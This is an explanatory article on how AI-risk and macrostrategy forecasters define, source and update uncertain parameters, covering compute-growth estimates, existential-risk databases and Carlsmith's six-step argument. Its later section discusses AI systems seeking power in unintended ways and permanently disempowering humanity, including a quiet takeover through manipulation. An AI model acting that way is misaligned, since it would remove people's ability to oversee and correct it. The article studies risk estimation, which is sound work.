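# Lists of uncertain parameters for AI-risk and macrostrategy models: how estimates are defined, sourced and kept current

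## What a list of uncertain parameters contains

Researchers who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) or try to estimate its dangers mostly use models, which are sets of equations that calculate some numbers from others. A parameter is a number that a model uses but does not calculate. Some parameters, such as the price of a computer chip, are easy to look up. Others are not well known, because they concern the future or because people disagree about how to measure them, so modellers have to estimate them. Several groups keep these estimates in shared spreadsheets, tables, dashboards and wikis. An entry is one row, with one estimate of one quantity from one source. A list is a registry if someone maintains it and every entry has a definition, a value, a source and a date, but many lists in use do not meet these conditions.

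### A model with three inputs

Training a large AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers call it training compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Suppose someone wants to know how long it will take until the largest training run reaches some amount R. If the largest run so far took C, and the largest runs grow by a factor g every year, the wait in years is

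$$t = \frac{\ln(R/C)}{\ln g}$$

There is some evidence for C and g. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on AI systems, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and that the compute used in such runs has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. If R is 10²⁹, the wait from the Grok 4 run is 3.3 years, with a range of 3.0 to 3.8 years across that interval. However, the formula needs future growth, and Epoch AI measured past growth. R is harder to estimate. If it stands for, say, the compute at which an AI system could do most scientific research, no one can measure it before that happens. Raising R from 10²⁹ to 10³² lengthens the wait to 7.6 years, and raising it to 10³⁵ lengthens the wait to almost 12. Changing one input at a time to see how far the answer moves is called a sensitivity analysis, and in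 this model the answer moves most with R, the input with the least evidence behind it.

A point estimate of an input is a single number, such as 5 for g. A probability distribution gives the probability of each range of values, such as a 90% chance that g lies between 4 and 6. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another holds, such as the chance of a 10²⁹ FLOP run by 2030 if the supply of chips keeps growing. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws a random value for each of a model's inputs from that input's distribution, calculates the output, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for the output.

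A shared list of inputs saves modellers from each repeating the same search and conversions. It also makes disagreements easier to trace. If two forecasters take the same value for a parameter from the list and still arrive at dates ten years apart, they must differ about something else.

A wrong value in a shared list can spread to every model that uses the list, and a well-known figure can spread the same way without one. *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Four years later, Lohn and Musser projected training costs from that rate and concluded that the growth was unsustainable, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). That paper used a much larger sample than *AI and compute* and found a doubling time of 5.7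 months for ordinary systems and 9.9 months for the very largest. The 9.9-month figure rests on 16 systems and may be partly noise. If it is right, any given multiple of today's compute takes almost three times as long to reach as Lohn and Musser's projection assumed. Models that share a wrong value will also tend to err in the same direction, and their agreement will look like independent evidence.

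### Three kinds of list

A collection gathers different people's estimates of one quantity. Sevilla and colleagues' paper has a small one, a table of three earlier findings on compute growth, with doubling times of about 3.4 months, about two years and more than two years. Michael Aird's database of estimates of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) is a larger one. Nobody has to choose between the entries in a collection. An entry is correct if the person gave that estimate on that date, even if the estimate was foolish.

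A parameter table holds the values that one model runs on, so somebody has to choose them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a much smaller table than most forecasts of AI timelines. It uses six inputs to project how many notable AI models will have used more than a given amount of compute. For three of the inputs, it tabulates a 2030 value in each of three scenarios and gives a reason for each value. Investment in the largest computing cluster, for example, is $200 billion in the median scenario, $30 billion in the conservative one and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI first picked higher investment figures for the median and aggressive scenarios, but lowered them because they implied an unreasonable demand for electricity. It also compared two of the inputs with forecasts elicited from 13 of its own staff. The chosen values greatly affect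 the projection, which is 235 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 in the median scenario, 61 in the conservative one and 528 in the aggressive one.

A tracker follows a measured quantity and replaces the old value whenever a new one comes in. One example is Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard marked as updated on 5 November 2026. Its entries become wrong if the quantities change and the entries aren't updated.

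Numbers can mislead when they are copied from one kind of list to another. Copying an estimate from a collection into a parameter table turns one person's opinion into a default value, which a model uses unless the user changes it. A figure copied from a tracker no longer updates. Epoch AI's 2025 projection has training compute growing by 4.6 times a year, while the dashboard now shows 5. That gap is small and may come from rounding or a different choice of models, but someone using the copied number would get no warning if the gap became large.

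### One entry, field by field

The entry below is an invented example that no registry contains in this form, but its figures come from an Epoch AI article on data up to May 2024.

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Definition | Growth in the compute of final training runs, for language models among the ten largest at release |
| Unit | Factor per year |
| Time window | Mid-2020 to May 2024 |
| Conditions assumed | No new limit on money, power or chips |
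| Central value | 5.0 |
| Interval | 3.1 to 7.3 (90%) |
| Source | Epoch AI |
| Date of estimate | 2024 |
| Date of last check | 5 November 2026, against the dashboard |
| Method | Exponential trend with one bend; interval from 1,000 resamplings of the data |
| Known objections | Leaves out experiments; the best models are not always the largest |

Without the definition, "growth of training compute" could mean any of several numbers in that article. Compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year for all notable models since 2010, 5.3 for models in the running top ten, and 9.5 for notable language models since June 2017. Over three years, these rates multiply compute by about 70, 150 and 860. An operationalisation is a definition exact enough that two people would measure the same thing. OpenAI's 2018 definition was too vague to qualify. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the chart and methods part of the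 same study, covers results that were "relatively well known" and "used a lot of compute for their time". Epoch AI changed its definition of a frontier model between 2022 and 2024, and the newer definition gives a noticeably faster trend. Anyone who compares the two editions without reading the definitions will see an acceleration that is partly due to the new definition.

Each value needs a stated unit, even when the unit seems obvious. The dashboard gives the same growth rate as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Without its unit, the 0.7 could be mistaken for 70% growth. OpenAI's 3.4 is a doubling time in months, equivalent to growth of 11.5 times a year. Misread as a factor per year, it would go from the fastest of these overall estimates to one of the slowest. Conversions also lose precision. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives growth of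 4.4 times a year and describes it as a doubling roughly every six months, but converting six months back gives only 4.0 times a year. Provenance, the record of where a value came from, therefore has to include any conversions.

Sevilla and colleagues' table gives the wrong end date for the two-year doubling in compute. It lists the period as 1959–2018, but their text, like OpenAI's original, ends it in 2012. The error makes the row contradict the one above it, which has compute doubling every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. With the correct date, the two rows describe successive periods.

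The conditions field matters most when someone uses a past trend to forecast. Epoch AI recommends its growth rate as a baseline that makes no allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. One possible bottleneck is the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. The median scenario in the 2025 projection also has investment slowing from 2030, so a modeller who extrapolates its figure of 4.6 to 2040 is applying it to years for which the projection does not use it.

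If an entry gives a range without a central value, users may each supply their own. For notable models since February 2022, Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth is 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. The midpoint is about 6.7, but the central estimate is 4.4, because growth factors multiply and the plain midpoint gives too much weight to the top of the range. If the entry gives only the central value, a user might compare 4.4 with the 4.1 for the whole period since 2010 and conclude that growth has sped up, although the interval is too wide to show that. The entry also needs to state the interval's probability level. Epoch AI's article dates a slowdown among frontier models to between October 2016 and August 2019, but the main text labels this an 80% interval and the appendix labels it a 90% one.

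An entry's source and date help readers tell whether two similar figures are separate estimates. The AI Impacts wiki page *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, quoting OpenAI's post, and adds that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations. OpenAI's post now gives 3.4 months. Because the wiki page names its source, readers can find out that the two figures are versions of one estimate and not the results of two studies that agree.

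The page was published on 17 May 2018 and is stamped as last modified in September 2022. The stamp records an external edit, and the claim is still the one from 2018. A reader who saw only the stamp could mistake the figure for a 2022 estimate. By then, Sevilla and colleagues had reported much slower growth and attributed the difference to the small samples and single trend line of earlier work. The entry is stale because the page still shows a figure that later evidence has superseded. Readers could have spotted this from a date of last check. The invented entry has such a date, but the check is imperfect because the dashboard tracks the five largest language models and the entry covers the ten largest.

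The most serious omission from the method entry is usually the list of data points the estimator excluded. Epoch AI left two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its frontier trend because most of their compute went into simulating games. Excluding them raises the estimated growth after 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year, which changes projected compute by more than a factor of three over five years. OpenAI's 2018 trend line, as its title indicates, ended at AlphaGo Zero.

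The last field, objections, records reasons why an accurate estimate may be unsuitable for a particular use. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5 times a year would have meant a factor of more than fifty. So the entry describes the largest runs and is a poor guide to the best models. It also leaves out experiments, and Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a minority of research compute spending at the three companies it compared. The wiki entry does not mention a related objection that AI Impacts had published on its own blog. *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* argues that OpenAI's figure describes only the best-funded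 projects, and is a poor guide to future progress if progress depends on the compute that a typical talented researcher has.

### Linch's list of key numbers

An early attempt at a shared list came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In *What are some key numbers that (almost) every EA should know?*, Linch (2021) asked readers of the movement's forum to help write one, modelled on *Latency Numbers Every Programmer Should Know* and the BioNumbers database's *Key Numbers for Cell Biologists*. The suggested entries included Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, the number of chickens in factory farms and the number of atoms in the observable universe.

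Upvotes, downvotes and comments were meant to decide which numbers to include. In practice, each vote applied to a whole answer, so readers could not vote separately on quantities in the same answer, such as the age of the Earth and the Chinese government's budget. The most popular answer, with a score of 70, named about forty quantities but gave no values. Comments worked better, at least for catching errors. When one contributor posted rough powers of ten, a reader pointed out within the hour that the figure for chicken deaths covered only the United States, and another reader corrected two exponents later that day.

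The highest-scoring reply, with a score of 92, came from a user called Pablo, who offered to turn the suggestions into flashcards. Linch advised that someone take "a strong editorial line" to avoid design by committee, and the editors did take over selection from the voters. Pablo and jablevine (2021) published the result in *Anki deck for "Some key numbers that (almost) every EA should know"* eleven days after the question. Each card had a front, a back and, at a reader's request, a source. One card asked for the "current" population of China, and Linch had it changed to the population in 2021. Another gave the years of chicken life affected per dollar spent on welfare campaigns. A reader objected that past successes would not repeat at that price, and Pablo added a link to the source's caveats.

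Pablo maintained the list for about two years, mostly when readers prompted changes. In June 2023 a reader asked whether there was a version with newer GDP figures. Pablo invited the reader to keep leaving comments until the update appeared, and made the update within days. Later that month another reader pointed out that a card saying malaria had killed some 50 billion people was probably wrong, and Pablo promised to remove it at the next update. The deck's files are in a public repository by benthamite (2021), *Some key numbers that every effective altruist should know*. In an archived copy, the latest of 46 changes dates from 17 July 2023.

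Pablo had made flashcards for most of the suggestions in the top answer, but he asked the thread for help with several that had no reliable source. These included the number of people working on AI safety, the world's total computing power, and the rate at which effective altruists should discount future money. They are much more like the uncertain inputs of a forecasting model than the age of the Earth is. The person who posted the answer didn't know of any great sources either, and wondered whether the numbers about the effective altruism movement were "too uncertain and dynamic" for flashcards.

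## The databases of existential risk estimates

Nobody knows the chance that humanity will go extinct this century, so a list of such chances can only record each person's estimate, ideally along with what they were estimating and how. Researchers published two such lists in 2020, the second developed partly from the first.

### Estimates filed with their methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroid impacts to AI. They compiled the claims between 2017 and 2020, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and listed each with the method and evidence behind it. They also judged whether the method suited its purpose and how well it was applied in the original study.

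Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group and usefulness of the results. The methods that were easiest to use mostly rated poorly on the other three criteria. One person's opinion rated high for ease of use and very low for handling uncertainty. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with probabilities for the links, had nearly the opposite ratings, and nobody had yet applied one directly to existential risk. Beard and colleagues wanted more use of structured elicitation, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise. In the literature they found, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

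A formal method doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two of the papers in the review estimated the risk that research on influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure, but their results differ by a factor of more than ten million, so a list that gave only one of them would be nearly useless.

Beard and colleagues complained mainly that researchers kept reusing estimates from badly executed studies when better ones existed, and that some of the repeated science was discredited. They partly blamed concern for reputation, since people who state their uncertainty or lay out their reasoning give critics something to attack. Seth Baum published a reply to the paper, Beard and colleagues answered it, and CSER recommends the exchange to anyone who makes or reuses such estimates.

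### The survey that everyone cited

*Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) announced the second collection on 15 April 2020. Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, had noticed that people interested in existential risk kept citing one source, an informal survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100, including 5% from superintelligent AI and 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. According to the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review, only 13 people took part; the survey's own report doesn't give the number of participants.

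Aird guessed that most of his readers had seen the survey's figures, and he believed they had contributed to his own career change. He quoted two biosecurity researchers, Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who thought the estimates were probably "highly subjective and unreliable". The survey did not correct for who chose to respond, and nobody had trained the respondents to give calibrated probabilities, where events called 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

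He expected the same thing to happen with the figures in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6. The largest risk he lists is AI whose goals do not match ours, at 1 in 10. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. Ord asked readers to treat these numbers as right only to an order of magnitude.

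Aird feared anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. Aird also feared an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it, and each new adopter looks like further evidence for it. For example, if ten writers repeat the 19% estimate, a reader may mistake it for the opinion of ten experts when it is still the median answer of 13 people in 2008.

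To reduce anchoring, he provided more estimates, hoping they would bias readers in different directions and partly cancel out. He also made a blank version of the spreadsheet and linked to it first, so that readers could write down their own numbers before seeing anyone else's. He asked people who then shared their estimates to note which earlier ones they had seen.

Few estimates were available to serve as anchors. In a version of Aird's sheet dated 20 May 2020, three sources supply 37 of the roughly 67 rows in the main tab: Ord (18), a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong (10), and the 2008 survey (9). The two sets of figures that worried Aird still appear in the sheet more often than almost any others.

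### How an estimate gets into the sheet

The sheet has columns for the estimator, the date, the thing estimated, the estimate, the source and any notes. Aird uses two more columns to mark whether he has properly read the source himself and whether the estimate also appears in Beard and colleagues' appendix. Many of the older entries have "No" in the first and "Yes" in the second, which shows that he took them second-hand. Unlike the invented entry in the previous section, the sheet has no column for the interval or the date of last check. Objections and assumed conditions are in the notes, if he recorded them.

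Aird converted every estimate to a percentage and kept the estimator's own wording in brackets, as in "~17% (~1 in 6)". "1 in 6" sounds rougher than 17%, and readers who want to calculate with the figure can start from the original. In the May 2020 version, one entry is missing its unit. It gives the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of how much excellent safety work could improve the expected value of the future as 0.05, with no percent sign, while the row below reads 0.005%. From the sheet alone, the 0.05 could mean 5% or 0.05%.

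Readers can suggest additions and corrections in comments but cannot edit the entries themselves. Aird copies the relevant suggestions into the sheet and credits the contributors. One commenter sent a remark by Frank Tipler from a book about the end of the world. Aird added the quotation but left the estimate column blank. He reasoned that someone who says a thing will happen might mean a probability above 50%, but might equally mean that people should pay more attention to it. He was also unsure whether Tipler meant extinction or only the end of civilisation as we know it.

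He was less strict when a source contained some numbers. For nuclear war, Aird multiplied a range of 2–20% by 30% to get the share of humanity's future potential that the risk removes. He entered the result, 0.6–6%, under the name of Peter McIntyre, who had written the source. According to the note, Aird did the multiplication and may have misread McIntyre, and the "200 years" in the source could be a typo for 100. Without that note, anyone copying the row would credit McIntyre with a range he never stated.

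Another tab lists sources that Aird found but did not use, mostly with his reasons. For example, Andrew Critch had offered a 99.99% chance that no asteroid will cause our extinction this century, but Aird thought Critch had given the number offhand to make a point. A survey of 395 people in the United States found median estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% for extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. Aird left it out because he was less interested in the general public's views. Readers may disagree with that choice, but they can at least see it, whereas most lists of estimates don't show what was left out.

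When Aird disagreed with Beard and colleagues, he recorded both views. Their appendix says that the 2008 survey set no time frame for its questions about particular risks. Aird thought this was wrong, entered "by 2100", and noted in every affected row that he wasn't certain.

### What the entries do not have in common

According to the front tab, most estimates within a category are not of exactly the same thing. Some are of extinction and others of existential catastrophe more broadly, and they cover periods from a single year to, in one case, millions of years. It can also be hard to tell what the estimator meant. In one interview, according to Aird's notes, Stuart Armstrong gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI, then changed it to 50% for a truly superintelligent system and 60% for AI in general. The database entry lists the corresponding risk as "50, 40, or 33%".

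Some entries measure something other than the probability of a catastrophe. Christiano's 10%, for example, is his estimate of how much failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. Either a 10% chance of losing all of that value or a 20% chance of losing half would give that figure. He called it "kind of a random number" and said he would give different ones if asked again.

The estimates also rest on different assumptions about how people will respond to risks. Beard and colleagues generally treated estimates as assuming business as usual, with people reducing risks about as much as they do now. Ord assumed that humanity would respond to growing risks with substantial efforts, and wrote that his numbers would otherwise have been much higher. Listing his 1 in 6 alongside a business-as-usual estimate therefore makes him look more optimistic than he is.

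One reader of Aird's post objected that such unconditional estimates don't directly help people decide what to do. If a 5% risk already accounts for everything humanity will do about it, a listener may conclude that nothing more can help. Aird replied, using invented numbers, that the person giving the 5% could add that the risk would be 1% if people took the problem somewhat more seriously than expected, and below 0.1% if they took it as seriously as they should. He still thought unconditional estimates were useful for comparing risks, since a risk 100 times larger than another probably deserves more attention. The objection seems right to me for spending decisions, because a funder needs the difference between two conditional estimates. The sheet has a separate tab for conditional estimates, but that tab held only six in May 2020.

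Aird also warned that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent. Many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length, so ten similar estimates may contain little more information than two or three. He later raised the risk of "hedge drift", in which a claim loses its qualifications as people repeat it. He admitted that a table of numbers encourages this, because readers look at the figures before the wording and context.

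### From a century's risk to a year's

Somebody later copied the May 2020 version and tried to make its estimates of total risk comparable by converting them all to yearly rates. If p is the probability of a catastrophe within n years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk q is

$$q = 1-(1-p)^{1/n}$$

For Ord's 17% over 100 years, this gives 0.19% a year. Dividing by 100 would give 0.17%, which is slightly too low because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier years. Starting from Ord's original 1 in 6 gives 0.18%, so rounding 1 in 6 to 17% changes the last digit of the annual figure.

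The copy has yearly rates for eight estimates. Besides Ord and the 2008 survey, the sources are the philosophers Will MacAskill and John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees, the forecasting site Metaculus, Wells, and Simpson. Wells and Simpson worked from the doomsday argument, a statistical argument about our place in human history. The copy's maker added the last column, a "subjective quality weighting".

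| Estimator | Event | Estimate | Years | Per year | Per century | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 17% | 100 | 0.19% | 17% | 1 |
| 2008 survey | Extinction | 19% | 92 | 0.23% | 20.5% | 10 |
| MacAskill | Existential catastrophe | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1 |
| Leslie | Extinction | 30% or more | 500 | 0.07% | 6.9% | 1 |
| Rees | End of present civilisation | 50% | 97 | 0.71% | 51.1% | 1 |
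| Metaculus | No living humans in 2100 | 1% | 80 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 3 |
| Wells | Extinction | 0.3–0.4% | 1 | 0.35% | 29.6% | 1 |
| Simpson | Global catastrophe | 0.2% | 1 | 0.20% | 18.1% | 1 |

The conversion makes the time periods comparable, but the estimates still refer to different events. It also hides some choices. Leslie's "30% or more" is treated as exactly 30%, and the Metaculus figure is the median forecast. The mean forecast was 8%, or 0.10% a year, about eight times the annual rate from the median. For three more estimates, including Nick Bostrom's "at or above 25%", the copy has no number of years, so the formula returned an error.

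Below these rows, the copy gives an unweighted mean of 0.22% a year and an unweighted median of 0.19%. Using the quality weights would lower the mean to 0.20% and give more than half of the total weight (10 of 19 units) to the 2008 survey, whose constant repetition had prompted Aird to build the database. The copy gives no reason for the weights.

The copy doesn't name its maker either. Someone working on discounting would need a yearly rate, and Dickens published an essay on that subject, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), within weeks of the May version. The discount rate determines how much less a philanthropist should value resources in later years, and extinction risk raises it because saved money does no good if humanity goes extinct before it is spent. Dickens cited Aird's database, but nothing in the copy connects it to him.

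Dickens also calculated that at a constant risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting another 10,000 years and a 1 in 10¹⁷⁴ chance of lasting another 200,000. Since our species has already survived for about 200,000 years, he found it implausible that such a rate could continue. He concluded that either the risk is much lower than 0.2%, or it is high now and will fall if we get through the present period. Aird questioned part of this argument, replying that our long survival shows that natural risks are low, but that human activity could still create a new and higher background risk. He thought the better reasons to doubt that such a rate would last were that people would try to lower it and that, if they failed for long enough, they would go extinct.

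For AI, the assumption of a constant yearly risk may fail within decades. Ord explained his 10% as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. That describes a single transition, whose risk is unlikely to be the same every year. Spread evenly, 10% a century is about 0.11% a year, or 2.1% over the first 20 years. If the whole transition happens within those 20 years, the risk over that period is the full 10%, or about 0.53% a year. A model of the next two decades that used the constant rate would then leave out almost four-fifths of the risk, and a model of the following eighty years would include risk that had already passed. An entry for AI risk therefore needs to indicate when the estimator expects the danger, which a yearly average doesn't show.

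### A database without a successor

In November 2025 the front tab of Aird's sheet still listed 1 May 2023 as the date of its last update. The sheet has become a poor guide to the estimators' current views. Aird had meanwhile made a similar database of nuclear risk estimates, whose design he considered better. He invited someone to copy the original sheet and add the improvements. He offered to review the new version, credit its maker and replace his own sheet with a link to it. In a comment on the post, he added that he could probably pay for a really good job. The invitation was still on the front tab in November 2025, so presumably nobody had completed the work.

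The nearest thing to a successor is AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, which covers only AI. It draws heavily on the database and lists 25 estimates, several of them from 2022 and 2023. The page is labelled an early draft that may contain errors, and it was last modified on 1 December 2023. Its best addition is a "Most Recent?" column, which helps readers avoid quoting a view that someone has since abandoned. For example, Armstrong's 33–50% from 2014 is marked "No", and his 5–30% from 2020 is marked "Yes".

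AI Impacts uses the column to mark both whether an estimate is the person's latest and whether it is a best guess rather than a conditional estimate, so a "No" can mean either that the figure is out of date or that it depends on some assumption. A person's latest estimate may also be for a different outcome than the earlier one. Katja Grace gave 7% in 2022 for AI destroying the world and 19% in 2023 for a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour. A reader who looked only at the numbers would think she had almost tripled her estimate. Rohin Shah's 5% from 2020 is marked "Yes", although he probably moved to about 9% that year, according to a note in Aird's sheet. If he did, the label is wrong unless he moved before the interview that supplied the 5%.

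AI Impacts also dropped some of Aird's caution. Aird left out Adam Gleave's figures for the chance that AI poses "a significant risk of harm" because he couldn't tell whether Gleave meant the chance of harm or the chance of a risk. AI Impacts includes three of them, ranging from 10–20% to 60–70% depending on how much safety work people do. Christiano's expected loss of value appears in a column headed "Probability". Peter Wildeford's 22% comes from a Slack channel and a private conversation, so outsiders can't check it.

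The more recent *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) mentions the database but doesn't use its numbers. It considers how much a funder should pay to reduce the risk by one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point. NunoSempere calculates one threshold by dividing the money available, $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk. With $9 billion, a total risk of 7% gives about $13 million per basis point, and a risk of 30% gives $3 million. Both percentages come from NunoSempere's own subjective estimate of the range, which a footnote suggests replicating by aggregating earlier estimates, such as those in the database. That would require discarding many of the entries, because the post deals with extinction and the database mixes extinction with other outcomes. The post appeared in July 2026, but NunoSempere calls it "very old work", done for the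 charity evaluator SoGive a few years earlier.

An up-to-date list would need to include a February 2026 survey taken before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety. The organisers asked for the probability that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

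The entry's notes would have to explain who the respondents were. They were attending a meeting about existential risk, so most presumably already thought the risk was serious. The published figures also leave out anyone who withheld consent. One critic argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing their outlook, then given them essays promoting certain priorities. The organisers accepted that the guests leaned towards one outlook, but replied that many had probably answered before reading much. The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

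The new median is equivalent to about 0.39% a year, compared with 0.23% for the 2008 survey when converted the same way. This 70% increase may not reflect a rise in expert concern, because the earlier question covered only extinction and neither group was a representative sample of experts.

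## Carlsmith's six probabilities, filled in by many people

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% may disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, whether its makers can control it, or whether people could stop it once it misbehaved, but the totals alone don't show which. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, breaks one version of the risk into six steps and gives each a probability. Reviewers, forecasters and forum readers have since filled in their own numbers, so the steps now serve as a small shared parameter list.

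### Six steps and one product

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries that an APS system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

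| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
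| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

If S₁ to S₆ are the steps, the probability that all of them happen is

$$P(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_6) = \prod_{i=1}^{6} P(S_i \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1})$$

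which gives Carlsmith's total of about 5%. The conditions are easy to lose in copying. His 40% for disempowerment applies only to worlds where misaligned systems have already done enormous damage. His unconditional probability of disempowerment is 5.4%, so anyone who copied the 40% without its condition would overstate it about sevenfold.

Carlsmith describes his estimate as highly unstable and admits that he operationalised some of the claims imprecisely. The trillion-dollar threshold is numerical, but participants in a 2023 workshop found that it fitted badly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. They also noticed that a few careful developers could still achieve alignment even if it was "much harder", so anyone estimating the chance of high-impact failures has to average over worlds with and without well-behaved systems to help with defence.

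Readers also objected to the 5% total. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report, one reader said it meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen. Carlsmith had said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the six premises. Another worry was the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting any claim into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability makes it look unlikely. Carlsmith agreed that this was a danger but replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold. He had added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

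In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Alex Bates, who reused the chain later that year, could find no new values for the steps. Raising either alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to 78% would bring the total to 10%, but these would be very different changes of mind. Anyone who runs the model on the six published values is therefore using Carlsmith's opinion from 2021, and those values no longer produce his stated total.

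### Values from reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked the report's reviewers for their own six probabilities. An interactive model from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, released in 2023, includes these in a menu. Users can run the calculation with one reviewer's values, several reviewers' side by side, the median, or their own, and can weight some reviewers more heavily. The median result is about 9%. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown, so the people who most disliked the model's form have little influence on its output.

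Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they gave 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe, with a total of 1%. But those three values multiply to 0.5%, so the total could not exceed that even if the first three steps were certain. The mismatch probably arose because Good Judgment aggregated each answer separately. The median of several people's products generally differs from the product of their medians, so a registry that stores only group values for the steps may not reproduce the group's own total. Carlsmith moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' estimates.

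### Bates's survey

Bates, who posts as Froolow, wanted estimates from many people for each step. In *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (2022), he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people mostly predicted when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe, and made few predictions about the steps in between. A commenter pointed him to the reviewers' spreadsheet. He also collected about twenty further estimates of single steps, mostly from Aird's database, but had to exclude most of that database because its questions did not match his.

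Bates ran his own survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), his entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks. Because that estimate assumed AGI had been built, Bates dropped Carlsmith's timelines step and 2070 deadline. He also added a question to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose with an AI under their control. He recruited 42 respondents through Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

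| Question, each assuming the ones above | All respondents | Self-described experts | Carlsmith's nearest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | 80% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% | 40% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | none |
| AGI meets "high-impact" inputs | 85.1% | 85.9% | 65% |
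| It scales to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 95% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% | 7.9% |

Some of these rows contain estimates of different quantities. Carlsmith's 65% is the chance that AI systems actually seek power and do great damage. Bates asked whether AGI would encounter inputs that give it the power to do damage, a weaker condition that should get a higher probability. He also found that respondents understood "alignment" differently.

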